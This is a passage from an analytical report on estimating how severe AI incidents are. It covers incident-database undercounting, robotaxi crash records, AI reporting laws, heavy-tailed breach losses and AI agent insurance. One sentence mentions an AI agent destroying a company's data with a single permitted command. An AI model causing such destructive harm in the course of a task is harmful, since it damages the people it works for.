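Counts for recent periods are incomplete partly because databases add some incidents long after they happen. Of the 148 incidents that the AIID added from May to July 2026, 53 are dated before 2026, and 12 of those are dated before 2025. According to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, the counts for past years keep changing for this reason. A chart of incidents by year therefore tends to show too few for the latest year.

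Epidemiologists face the same problem with recent cases of a disease and correct for it using past reporting delays. If 60% of a year's incidents typically have entries by the end of that year, and the database has 600 at that point, the eventual total should be about 1,000. These estimates are called nowcasts. At a US National Institute of Standards and Technology workshop in May 2026, McGregor urged others to build them for AI incidents.

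The correction assumes that reporting delays follow a stable pattern, but targeted searches disrupt that pattern. The Kosovo search added six incidents from 2025 at once. A nowcast that treated their delays as typical would predict a similar batch of late entries for 2026, but those entries would appear only if someone repeated the search.

Reporting delays also depend on the kind of harm, and so on its size. A fatal robotaxi crash is in the news within hours, while a large fraud may stay hidden until prosecutors act. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database's home page featured a romance scam in Taiwan that began in 2022 and allegedly took at least $28 million from more than 20,000 people with the help of voice-changing software. Prosecutors had announced the indictments only that September. If large frauds generally take longer to surface than small ones, the data for recent years will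 include too few of them, and the tail will look too thin until they are reported. A separate correction for each size of harm would help, but there are too few large frauds to estimate their delays well.

A correction for reporting delay estimates what the database will eventually contain. That may still be a small part of what happened, because the correction cannot recover harms that are never entered.

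### Matching two databases

Capture-recapture is meant to estimate how many harms are missing from every database. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking the fish in a first catch, releasing them, and checking what fraction of a second catch is marked. If the two catches contain n₁ and n₂ fish, and m fish appear in both, the estimated population is n₁n₂/m. Two databases with 1,000 incidents each and 500 in common would give an estimate of 2,000 incidents in total.

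The formula requires that an incident's presence in one database doesn't make it more or less likely to be in the other. Suppose 10,000 harms occur, newspapers report 2,000 of them, and each database independently picks up half of those. Each then has 1,000 incidents, with 500 in common, and the estimate is again 2,000. The method correctly estimates the number of harms that newspapers reported but misses the other 8,000.

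Mengesha and colleagues think that the AIID and the AIM draw on substantially overlapping sources and reflect the same patterns of news coverage. The link between the AIID and AIAAIC is more direct, since Agarwal and Nene list AIAAIC as the submitter of 25 of the AIID's 657 incidents. Shared sources and submissions make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Atherton's searches probably have the opposite effect, because Atherton looks for stories that international media missed, which adds incidents that other databases are less likely to have.

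Differences in the size of harms bias the estimate even when the databases share no sources. Suppose two databases independently include each of the 10,000 harms from the earlier example with probability 0.1√x, where x is the harm's size. Each database has about 1,495 incidents and they have 280 in common, so the estimated total is about 7,980. This is too low because the large harms are likely to be in both databases, which inflates the overlap.

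Estimating the count separately for each size range removes much of this error. With the ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and above 100, the estimates add up to about 9,180. The estimated share of harms above 100 is 0.11%, compared with a true share of 0.1% and a raw share of 0.67%. So capture-recapture could in principle correct the severity distribution as well as the count, if the databases were independent and recorded size in comparable units.

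It would also need reliable matching. If the analyst missed a fifth of the 500 shared incidents in the first example, the estimate would rise from 2,000 to 2,500. Composite entries often have no counterpart in the other database, and details such as dates may not match. In the data that Jiao and colleagues merged, incidents from the AIM have a full date, while those from the AIID and AIAAIC have only a year.

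Adding a third database lets researchers estimate how strongly the databases in each pair depend on each other, but not detect harms that all three miss for the same reason. A list that doesn't rely on the news would be far more valuable. Mandatory records, such as the collision reports California requires, come closest, though each covers only one kind of harm.

### Bounding what is missing

Some analysts report the full range of answers consistent with the data instead of a single estimate. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend this for AI incident databases, which they expect to favour highly visible events. They want to know how much more often failures lead to harm when systems act with less human oversight, and suggest bounds of a kind developed by the economist Charles Manski. These bounds widen as the fraction of unreported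 incidents, ρ, increases. Srivastava and Sah leave calculating them from real incidents to future work.

The same idea applies to the severity distribution. Let p be the share of recorded harms above some size. The true share is p(1 − ρ) if none of the missing harms is that large, and p(1 − ρ) + ρ if all of them are. In the first database, p is 0.67% and ρ is 85%, so the true share of harms above 100 lies between 0.1% and 85%. The range is even wider if the analyst doesn't know ρ.

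These bounds require no assumption about which harms go missing, but they are far too wide to be useful. Under the modest assumption that a larger harm is always at least as likely to get into the database as a smaller one, the recorded share is at least as large as the true share, and the range shrinks to between 0.1% and 0.67%. The analyst doesn't need to know β or the shape of π.

For sudden, public harms such as vehicle crashes, the assumption is plausible if duplicates are removed first. It would be hard to defend for a mixture that includes secret failures or losses spread over millions of people, because the largest harms may be among the least likely to appear in the database. For such a mixture, the upper bound returns to 85%.

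## How the databases compare with mandatory records

Self-driving cars are one of the few AI systems with a record of harm that doesn't depend on news coverage. Since 2014, California has required companies that test these cars on its roads to report their collisions. A federal order added a nationwide record in 2021.

### The California comparison

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares AIID incidents with California collision reports month by month. The AIID data cover 75 incidents dated July 2014 to February 2025 and 565 news reports about them. The California data contain 793 collision reports, which companies must file within ten days or face penalties. Even if all 75 AIID incidents were California collisions, which they aren't, the AIID would have fewer than one incident for every ten collisions reported to the state.

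The monthly counts have a correlation of 0.123, so one series explains about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the AIID series by two months, to allow for slow news coverage, raises the correlation to 0.199, which is still not statistically significant.

The study also sorted each month into one of six phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion", according to the level and trend of the counts. The two series agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a κ (kappa) of 0.062, barely above the zero expected by chance. The method made some of the disagreement inevitable. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the months, which put them in the phase "no evidenced occurrence", but California had at least one collision every month and so never entered that phase. The two series agreed in 13 of the other 39 months.

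The study reports an overlap of 85 months, but its stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. Its calculations seem to use 85, because it reports 46 months as 54% of the overlap, and 46 is 54% of 85 but 62% of 74. An 85-month window starting in January 2019 would end in January 2026, eleven months after the last AIID incident in the sample. If the comparison counted those eleven months as empty, it would have understated the agreement. Both statistics are therefore approximate until someone recalculates them.

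The two records diverged after October 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian and the company suspended its service. Cruise had been filing six to eight collision reports a month, and that number fell to nearly zero. In the AIID, incidents rose slightly over the following six months, which the study attributes to the surge in media coverage. The AIID's news reports were more useful to a human reader. From the AIID alone, the researchers could date Waymo's first California incident to 2016, Cruise's arrival to 2022 and its exit to 2023.

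The weak correlation is little help in judging whether the AIID misses large harms. California's list includes every scrape, because any property damage counts. If the AIID recorded every fatal crash and no scrapes, its monthly counts would still hardly correlate with the state's. The two series also cover different cars, since the AIID sample includes incidents in other states and Teslas under human supervision. The study compares only totals. A better test would match individual crashes and calculate the share with an AIID entry for each grade of injury, which would directly estimate the inclusion probability in the selection model.

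### Severity in the self-driving case study

The study rated 33 of the 75 incidents (44%) as negligible, 39 (52%) as minor, three (4%) as substantial and none as severe. These ratings can't be a distribution of physical harm, because they put two fatal crashes at minor or negligible: a 2016 crash that killed a Tesla driver using Autopilot, and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. One death is enough for "substantial" on the MIT scale for physical harm.

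This is because the study took its ratings from a field for overall national-security impact, which the researchers acknowledge seems to capture regulatory or societal impact rather than injury. Their three highest-rated incidents are a Waze navigation incident during a wildfire in 2017, allegations in 2021 that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a crash in which a Cruise driverless car dragged a pedestrian. Only the Cruise incident was a driverless-car crash. The severity analysis dates that crash to January 2023, though the study elsewhere gives the correct month, October.

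The researchers weighted the three levels 1, 3 and 10 to look for a trend. They describe the number of incidents as flat, with a slope of 0.006 a month and a p-value of 0.775. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if there were no real trend.) The severity-weighted total rose by 0.011 a month, with a p-value of 0.078, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. They suggest that incidents may be shifting towards higher impact.

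That reading is inconsistent with the study's other figures. In a second model in its appendix, the number of incidents rises by 43.6% every 37 months, with a p-value of 0.007. At an average of about 0.6 incidents a month, this is again a slope of 0.006. The two analyses therefore give the same slope and differ only on whether it could be due to chance. With the study's reported monthly variance of 0.75, a slope of 0.006 over 128 months is almost three standard errors from zero, so the count probably did rise. The average incident has a weight of 2.4, so if incidents had become more frequent but no more severe, the weighted total would have risen by about 0.014 a month, more than the 0.011 observed.

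The three high-weight events don't change this. Two of them fall in the second half of the period, but if three events happened at random times, at least two would do so 50% of the time. Incidents with that rating do occur, but three are too few to show whether they are becoming more common.

The study also divides incidents by miles driven. From December 2020 to November 2024, companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and the AIID gained 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate fell over that period, but the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274). The mileage looks too low. No month in the series exceeds 1.05 million miles, so the 2024 total is at most 12.6 million. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, cite company figures of 18.5 million driverless miles that year for Waymo in San Francisco and Los Angeles alone. The state's figures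 probably cover testing and leave out paid service. With the missing miles included, the rate would have fallen faster.

### The federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US traffic-safety regulator, collects crash reports from the manufacturers and operators named in its Standing General Order. They must report a qualifying crash if the driving software was active at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The thresholds depend on the type of system, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains:

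- For automated driving systems, which do all the driving under set conditions, a report is due after a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or property damage above a minimum.
- For driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot, which needs an attentive driver, tow-aways and property damage alone don't count.

The minimum for property damage dates from June 2025. Before then, operators of automated systems had to report any physical contact.

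The resulting records come much closer to a full severity distribution than anything in the incident databases. Teoh and colleagues, at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, read the reports on 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed incidents that were not crashes, happened off public roads or involved a human driving, as well as two without a usable description, which left 736 crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78% of these to the police. The table gives the injuries in all 736 crashes and in the 159 that they considered reportable or possibly reportable.

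| Worst injury in the crash | All crashes | Possibly reportable to police |
|---|---|---|
| None | 641 (87%) | 104 (65%) |
| Minor | 56 (7.6%) | 25 (16%) |
| Moderate | 13 (1.8%) | 10 (6.3%) |
| Serious | 6 (0.8%) | 6 (3.8%) |
| Death | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown, but not fatal | 20 (2.7%) | 14 (8.8%) |

The same six serious crashes make up 0.8% of the first column and 3.8% of the second. Raising the reporting threshold keeps the worst cases and removes most of the others, so the average reported crash looks more severe. The 2025 amendment raised the threshold, so comparing severity before and after it is risky.

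The difference in thresholds also affects comparisons between types of system. According to Traffic Technology Today's coverage of NHTSA's first data release in 2022, one of the 130 crashes involving automated systems resulted in serious injuries. For driver assistance, 11 of the 98 crashes with injury information involved a serious injury or a death. Part of this gap comes from the higher threshold for driver assistance, and part may come from where and how fast people use it.

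Newer data for automated systems have a similar shape. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,477 crashes up to June 2025, of which 90.45% caused no injury, 7.38% a minor injury and 2.17% a moderate injury or worse. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses the most recent file, which runs to August 2026, and reduces 3,773 filings to 2,450 separate incidents. From 2021 to 2024, 12.4% of incidents involved an airbag deployment or an injury above a fairly low grade. The share for later incidents works out at 13.3%, so there is little sign that severity changed.

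The share of severe crashes, however, rises from 29% in the earlier period to 50% in the later one if any tow also counts as a sign of severity. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did, although the automated car was usually the one standing still. Fleet operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. The rise may therefore mostly reflect how companies recover their cars.

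### What the injury grades leave open

A mandatory report shows that a crash happened while the software was running, but not that the software caused it. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), an NHTSA analysis of 1,493 crashes, found that the automated car was stationary in about 60% of the crashes that happened with the system engaged. In rear-end crashes involving light vehicles, the automated car was the one struck 97% of the time.

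The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reports that in Scottsdale in June 2026, an SUV travelling at high speed hit a Waymo car waiting at a red light, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. The crash belongs in the federal file with a grade of "serious", but the AIID's editors might well exclude it, since much the same harm would probably have followed if a person had been driving the Waymo car.

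Injury grades also depend on how many people are present. About half of the driverless cars in these crashes had nobody inside. Among the more severe crashes that Jang compared, someone was injured in 14% of those with an empty automated car and 44% of those with an occupied one. The severity distribution could therefore shift simply because a company carries more passengers per trip.

The absence of deaths from the 736 crashes is only weak evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers, because they drove only about 50 million miles without a driver in that period. Human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million. At that rate, a fleet would have about a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash. The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger. Teoh and colleagues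 found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

These rates could be calculated only because Waymo publishes its mileage. The federal order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive, so for most companies the files can show the mix of injuries but not the risk per mile. NHTSA lists other gaps. Makers of driver-assistance systems may never hear of a crash if the car can't transmit data, so a company with better telemetry can look worse. First reports may also be incomplete. Companies must update them if they receive new information, but they don't have to investigate further.

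Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the description of a crash confidential, which is a serious loss of information about the worst crashes. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson described three more fatal crashes in which Tesla's software was reportedly active (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). Because the records are redacted, it is unclear how much the public can learn from them about what the software did.

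Even complete crash records would not be enough to estimate the tail exponent for AI harms in general. Their injury grades are ordinal, like the severity ratings in the incident databases, and a car crash can kill only as many people as are in or near the vehicles. A thin tail for robotaxi harms would therefore not be evidence that harms from fraud, cyberattacks or military targeting also have thin tails.

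### Other reporting duties

Medical devices have the longest-running comparable system. US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes these reports, and researchers have used them to count deaths linked to surgical robots. In that study, 1.4% of the reports involved a death, 13% an injury and 76% a malfunction. The system therefore captures many failures that hurt nobody. It wasn't built to track AI, so analysts have to work out which devices use AI and whether the AI played any part in what happened.

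The newer laws target AI specifically but will provide much less public data.

| Reporting duty | Start | What companies must report | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025 | Serious incidents | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | August 2026 in the original Act; the European Commission later proposed a delay | Serious incidents | No duty to publish |
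| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No duty to publish individual reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No duty to publish individual reports |

The EU Act has the lowest threshold of the three laws. Its definition of a serious incident closely resembles the OECD's, so a single death is enough. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the definition excludes many harms that most people would call serious. Reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities and reports on general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office, and no one is required to combine them. To estimate a severity distribution, a researcher would need access to both sets and a common measure of harm.

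The state laws apply only to a handful of frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. A bank that uses an AI model to set interest rates, or a hospital that uses one to read scans, would not have to report anything. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. It adds a requirement that large developers have annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If the auditors examine incident reporting, they may find failures that a company should have disclosed.

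California's law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. So high a threshold leaves few events for estimating the exponent, though it is otherwise not a problem, because the Hill estimator discards smaller losses anyway. At one catastrophe a year, it would take 35 years to collect the 35 or so losses needed for a useful estimate of an exponent near 1.5. Security breaches and losses of control can enter the record sooner, but they may involve little measurable harm, so adding them to the same list would not speed up the estimate.

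A record of catastrophes alone also doesn't show how many failures occurred in total. Ten reports above the threshold could come from a thousand failures or from ten million, so the chance that a failure becomes a catastrophe could be one in a hundred or one in a million. Regulators could estimate that chance by collecting full reports on every large failure and brief reports on a random sample of small ones. They would need to know the sampling rate, but companies wouldn't need to document every minor error.

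## What loss records from other fields suggest about AI

The new reporting laws will take years to produce enough reports of large losses for a useful estimate, and insurers face the same shortage. They normally estimate the size of losses from closed claims, which are already settled and have a known final cost. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) says that no such claims history exists yet for AI agents. Analysts therefore borrow from fields with longer records, and their estimates depend heavily on which record they choose.

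### Tails in older loss records

*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* collects estimates of the tail exponent from several fields. One set covers over 40,000 operational losses at banks from fraud, mistakes and failed systems. The exponent lies between 0.7 and 1.2 across eight lines of business, and is below 1 in six of them. For nuclear accidents and the cost of cyber incidents, the exponents are around 0.6 to 0.7. Most of these exponents are below 1, which implies an infinite mean.

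Deaths from terrorism seem to have a thinner tail, with an exponent of about 1.4 in Clauset and colleagues' power-law fit.

*Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak, 2025) analyses 4,055 observations of losses and deaths from floods, storms and extreme temperatures in the European Union between 1980 and 2023, and fits generalized Pareto tails to the largest. The largest 5% of losses make up 64% of the total, and the smallest 75% make up only 7%. The paper estimates with 95% probability that a loss as bad as the worst 1% would cost between about €5 billion and €37 billion.

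These shares can't be converted directly into an exponent, because a single Pareto curve doesn't fit the losses. If one did, a 64% share for the top 5% would imply α ≈ 1.2, and the smallest 75% of losses would make up 19% of the total, but they make up only 7%. The European data also have a familiar reporting problem. The number of extreme losses has stayed fairly steady, but their share of all recorded losses has fallen, probably because people now report more of the small ones.

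The exponents available to borrow from these fields vary widely. With an exponent of 0.6, about one in 63 losses above the threshold is more than a thousand times the threshold, compared with about one in 16,000 with an exponent of 1.4.

### The dispute over data breaches

Data breaches are probably the closest of these fields to AI. They involve software, they have a natural unit of size (the number of personal records exposed), and US states require companies to disclose them. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to breaches with more than 70,000 victims. Two teams later used larger data sets and reached opposite conclusions about whether breaches were getting worse.

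Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) found no growth in the size of US data breaches in *Hype and heavy tails*. They used 2,253 breaches of all sizes from 2005 to September 2015, collected by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a Californian nonprofit. They fitted more than 20 distributions to the sizes, and only the lognormal passed their test. They then split the breaches into malicious ones, such as hacks, and negligent ones, such as lost laptops, and tried models in which each group's typical size could change over time. For both groups, the best model had a constant typical size, with a median of 3,141 records for malicious breaches and 383 for negligent ones.

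Edwards and colleagues blamed heavy tails for the alarming figures in industry reports. In one report, the number of exposed records rose by 493% in a year, but that figure included a breach first put at 200 million records and later corrected to 3.1 million. After the correction, the rise was 282%. When Edwards and colleagues simulated breaches with no trend, a rise of that size still occurred in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons.

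*The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) covers only the 619 breaches worldwide that exposed more than 50,000 records between January 2007 and April 2015. These were under 10% of all events but contained over 99% of the exposed records. The best model was a Pareto curve with an upper limit, whose exponent fell from 0.57 to 0.37 over the period. The limit was about 200 million records in 2015, and Wheatley et al. expected it to grow by half in five years.

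The table, calculated from the published parameters, shows what the two models imply for a breach that exposes at least 50,000 records. The comparison is rough because the lognormal describes malicious breaches in the United States and the Pareto describes all breaches worldwide.

| Chance of exceeding | Edwards and colleagues' lognormal | Wheatley and colleagues' Pareto, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million records | 20% | 30% |
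| 10 million | 3.5% | 10% |
| 100 million | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 1 billion | 0.03% | 0 |

The teams disagreed less about the shape of the tail than their summaries suggest. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that their lognormal fits imperfectly above a million records, and they consider the 2008 power law indistinguishable from the tail of their curve. Both teams found that the number of large breaches per year was roughly stable. They disagreed mainly about whether large breaches were getting larger, and several choices contributed to that difference.

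The difference in threshold mattered most. When the median breach in a data set exposes only a few hundred or a few thousand records, small breaches dominate the fit and the largest few have little influence. The models also allowed for different kinds of change. Edwards and colleagues let the median of the lognormal move but kept its spread fixed, so their model was poorly suited to detecting a tail that grew heavier while the typical breach stayed the same size. Wheatley and colleagues let the tail exponent change.

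Edwards and colleagues repeated their analysis for breaches of at least 500,000 records and again found no trend. But this left only 93 malicious and 121 negligent breaches, and they selected models with a criterion that penalises every extra parameter. In Wheatley and colleagues' data, a trend in the exponent improves the fit by 7.4 on that criterion's scale, just above the penalty of 6.4 for a sample of 619. In a sample of about 100, a trend of the same strength would typically improve the fit by only about 2, while the penalty would be more than 4.5. Their failure to find a trend among large breaches is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

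How the breaches were grouped also mattered. Only 469 of the 781 malicious breaches were hacks by outsiders, and insiders committed most of the others, so combining them would have diluted a trend confined to hacks.

*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) reexamined breach sizes using 1,713 US breaches of more than 10,000 records from 2005 to September 2017. Hacks were becoming both more frequent and larger, and their tail exponent fell from about 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. However, a lognormal and a Pareto with an upper limit fitted about equally well, so the extra data did not settle the shape of the distribution.

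Neither earlier model predicted the newer data well. The largest breach exposed 3 billion records at a web company, about a fifth of the 14 billion in the whole data set and about ten times the limit that the 2015 paper had projected for 2020. That paper had warned that the limit might not hold, since Facebook alone had data on 1.4 billion users, and that nuclear accidents and financial crashes had also produced outliers beyond the usual distribution. The lognormal model allowed for such a breach but gave it only about a 0.3% chance of happening within three years. The 2015 model had a heavier tail, but it ruled out the breach entirely because its upper limit was based on past breaches. An upper limit on AI harms estimated from past incidents could be just as far off.

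Later evidence supports Wheatley and colleagues on the growth of hacks, at least when size is measured in records. But their 2019 paper cites a study in which the cost of breaches was not getting worse, presumably because companies had become better at limiting the damage. Large breaches also cost less per record. If cost is proportional to the number of records raised to a power b, a tail exponent of α for records becomes α/b for cost. The paper cites estimates of b of 0.76 for moderate breaches and 0.3 for a sample that includes larger ones. With α = 0.37, these give cost exponents of 0.49 and 1.23. Without an upper limit, the mean cost of the same set of breaches would be infinite under the first estimate and finite under the second.

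### How studies of AI insurance set loss sizes

Xu and colleagues propose to price insurance for AI agents one task at a time, using a log of the agent's actions and the value of what it could damage. They estimate losses by combining observations with assumptions.

| Input | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What agents do | 1,000 logs of coding agents | Observed |
| Types of loss | 10,037 public cyber incidents | Observed, but in another field |
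| Scale of losses in dollars | 31 public cases | Mostly reported amounts, few of them involving AI |
| Chance that a task fails | Probability curves guided by benchmark results | Assumed |
| Value at risk | $2,000 to $250,000 on average, by type of customer | Assumed |
| Distribution of losses | A lognormal for each type of task | Assumed |

The 31 cases include an airline chatbot's wrong advice about fares, which cost $812, and a cyberattack on the payment company Change Healthcare, which was projected to cost $2.3 billion. Xu and colleagues use the cases to check whether their scale is plausible, not to estimate how often such losses occur. They take only categories from the cyber incidents. Expert reviewers accepted 295 of 300 labels without changes, but the review assessed whether the labels were reasonable and can't confirm the dollar amounts.

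The assumed average loss from a failure is $501,000 for financial tasks, $24,300 for coding, $13,400 for web and support work and $4,100 for documents. The anchor for the upper tail of financial losses is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of an error in its automated trading. Yet under the assumed lognormal distribution, only about one failure in 17 million would cause a loss that large.

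The cause is the spread of the curve, measured by σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the loss. Xu and colleagues set σ at 1.5 for financial tasks and at 1 or less for the others. Wheatley and colleagues (2019) cite a database of operational losses with 1,579 breach-related losses above $100,000, which have a median of $1.5 million and a mean of $43 million. A lognormal with that median and mean has a σ of about 2.6. With that σ and the same median as before, the average financial loss would rise from $501,000 to about $4.7 million, and the chance of a loss as large as Knight Capital's would rise to about one in 900 failures. Losses from single agent tasks may well vary less than losses from whole breaches, but nobody has the claims data to show it.

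Xu and colleagues say that their results can rank insurance policies but are not final prices. That seems right for ordinary losses but less certain for the tail, where the ranking could depend on σ too.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, expect agents to change too fast for claims data to keep up, and suggest that insurers use performance test scores as a partial substitute. They also compare an index of AI incidents with an index of AI usage, and check how much the result depends on the individual data series behind the indices. This comparison addresses the number of incidents per unit of exposure, not the size of each loss. They also describe a catastrophe in which $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output, but this is a scenario, not an estimate from past losses.

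### What company filings add

Financial filings may be another source of cost data, because companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues matched their incidents to 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, they found filings from both before and after the event.

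In half of these cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. When a company had already warned of the risk, it usually left the warning unchanged after the incident or made only general edits. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves.

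The study can't recover costs because the filings it examines mostly describe kinds of risk without giving amounts. If a filing doesn't mention a risk, the incident may have cost the company nothing, or the company may not have disclosed the cost. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell these cases apart.

Adding dollar figures would not be enough to fix this. Whether a loss is important enough to disclose depends on the company's size, so a loss that a small firm must disclose may be trivial for Alphabet. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents, so most of the sample has a very high disclosure threshold. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involve no SEC-registered company.

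An incident's cost to a company can also differ greatly from the harm it causes. In one incident, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. The publishers bore that loss, and Alphabet's filings did not cover this type of risk. A severity distribution built from company accounts would leave out most harms of this kind, however large. Insurance and operational-loss databases record costs to companies in much the same way, so severity estimates that draw on them could have the same gap.

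### How far the borrowed numbers carry over

There is a good case for using loss records from other fields to estimate the severity of AI incidents. AI agents work with the same databases, payment systems and customer accounts as other software, so many of their failures will cause familiar losses, such as leaked data or an interrupted service. Similar legal liabilities will often apply. Trout and colleagues report that most of the AI risk insurers now carry comes from existing cyber, professional and general liability policies that don't mention AI. Insurers would therefore pay for many AI losses under the same contracts as older kinds of loss.

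Xu and colleagues found that 10,036 of 10,037 cyber incidents fit at least one of the loss categories they designed for AI agents. This offers some support for borrowing cyber loss data, but borrowing requires AI losses to resemble past cyber incidents, and some clearly don't. Families have sued over deaths that they link to chatbots, and a database of breaches and outages contains nothing comparable. An agent can also destroy a company's data with a single permitted command, without any attacker, and controls that limit the damage from intruders may do little to stop it.

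The speed of AI development is a further difficulty. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, a claim that takes two years to settle would involve a system that could complete tasks only about a sixty-fourth as long as current systems can. The breach data changed considerably within a decade, even though the underlying systems were evolving more slowly.

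Loss records from other fields are better for testing a model of AI losses than for supplying its parameters. They make it unreasonable to assume a thin tail without evidence. An insurer could check whether its conclusions hold for tail exponents from about 0.4 to 1.4, roughly the range in those records, but the records don't justify picking one value from that range for AI.

### When one failure reaches many users

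Many customers depend on the same few models, which is the strongest reason for caution. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so the largest must account for over a quarter. A defect in that provider's model could cause losses across all those deployments at once.

Capping each customer's loss does not solve this problem. Suppose a million businesses use the same model, and each has a 1% chance per year of a failure that costs $50,000, the most its policy will pay. The failures could be independent or could all come from one shared defect.

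| Total loss per year | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $500 million | $500 million |
| Typical year | $490–510 million | Zero |
| Worst year in a hundred | About $512 million | $50 billion |
| Standard deviation | $5 million | $5 billion |

The chance of a loss and the cap are the same for every business in both columns, yet the worst year is about a hundred times as costly when they fail together. Insurers usually reduce uncertainty by adding customers, but that works only for the independent part of the risk. Xu and colleagues prove that, with a shared failure of probability q, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

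q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

as the number of customers grows. Here μ₁ is the average loss when the shared failure happens and μ₀ the average when it doesn't. In the example, q is 0.01, μ₁ is $50,000 and μ₀ is zero. The standard deviation is therefore about $5,000 per customer, ten times the average loss of $500, however many customers the insurer has.

Xu and colleagues use the same 1% and $50,000 to illustrate the scale of the problem, and calculate an extra $500 million for a million customers, which is the expected cost. An insurer that set aside only this amount would be $49.5 billion short if the failure happened.

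Real defects differ in how far they spread. A fault in a minor plug-in might affect a few dozen businesses, and a faulty update to a leading model might affect hundreds of thousands. Let M be the number of businesses that a defect reaches, and suppose that M has a Pareto tail with exponent α, up to the total number of users. If each affected business loses the capped amount c, the total loss is cM, and

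P(cM > x) = P(M > x/c) ∝ x^(−α)

The total loss has the same tail exponent as the number of businesses affected. If α = 1, every defect affects at least one business, and losses are capped at $50,000 per business, then about one defect in 1,000 costs more than $50 million, and about one in 100,000 costs more than $5 billion. Halving the cap would halve these amounts but leave the exponent unchanged. The tail ends at the loss from a defect that reaches every user, which is $50 billion in this example.

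The Pareto shape for M is an assumption, and nobody has yet measured how widely defects in AI models spread. Future insurance claims may not help much. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to temporarily exclude risks they can't yet insure, such as losses from failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. Those exclusions would protect insurers from ruin but keep the largest shared failures out of the claims data, so a tail fitted to those claims would be too thin.

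## Whether large harms are growing as AI agents spread

AI agents carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, changing files or sending payments, rather than only answering questions. As companies hand more work to agents, many people expect large AI harms to grow. That could mean more large incidents each year, or that large incidents make up a bigger share of all incidents. It could also mean that the tail of the severity distribution has become heavier, so that an incident that is already large is more likely to be enormous.

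### Three kinds of growth

The table shows how these claims differ. Its first row describes an invented year with 10,000 incidents, whose harms follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1. Each later row changes one thing about that year and gives the expected numbers.

| Year | Incidents | Larger than 100 | Share larger than 100 | Larger than 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
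| Twice as many incidents | 20,000 | 20 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| Every harm twice as large | 10,000 | 28 | 0.28% | 0.03 |
| Heavier tail (α = 1.25) | 10,000 | 32 | 0.32% | 0.1 |

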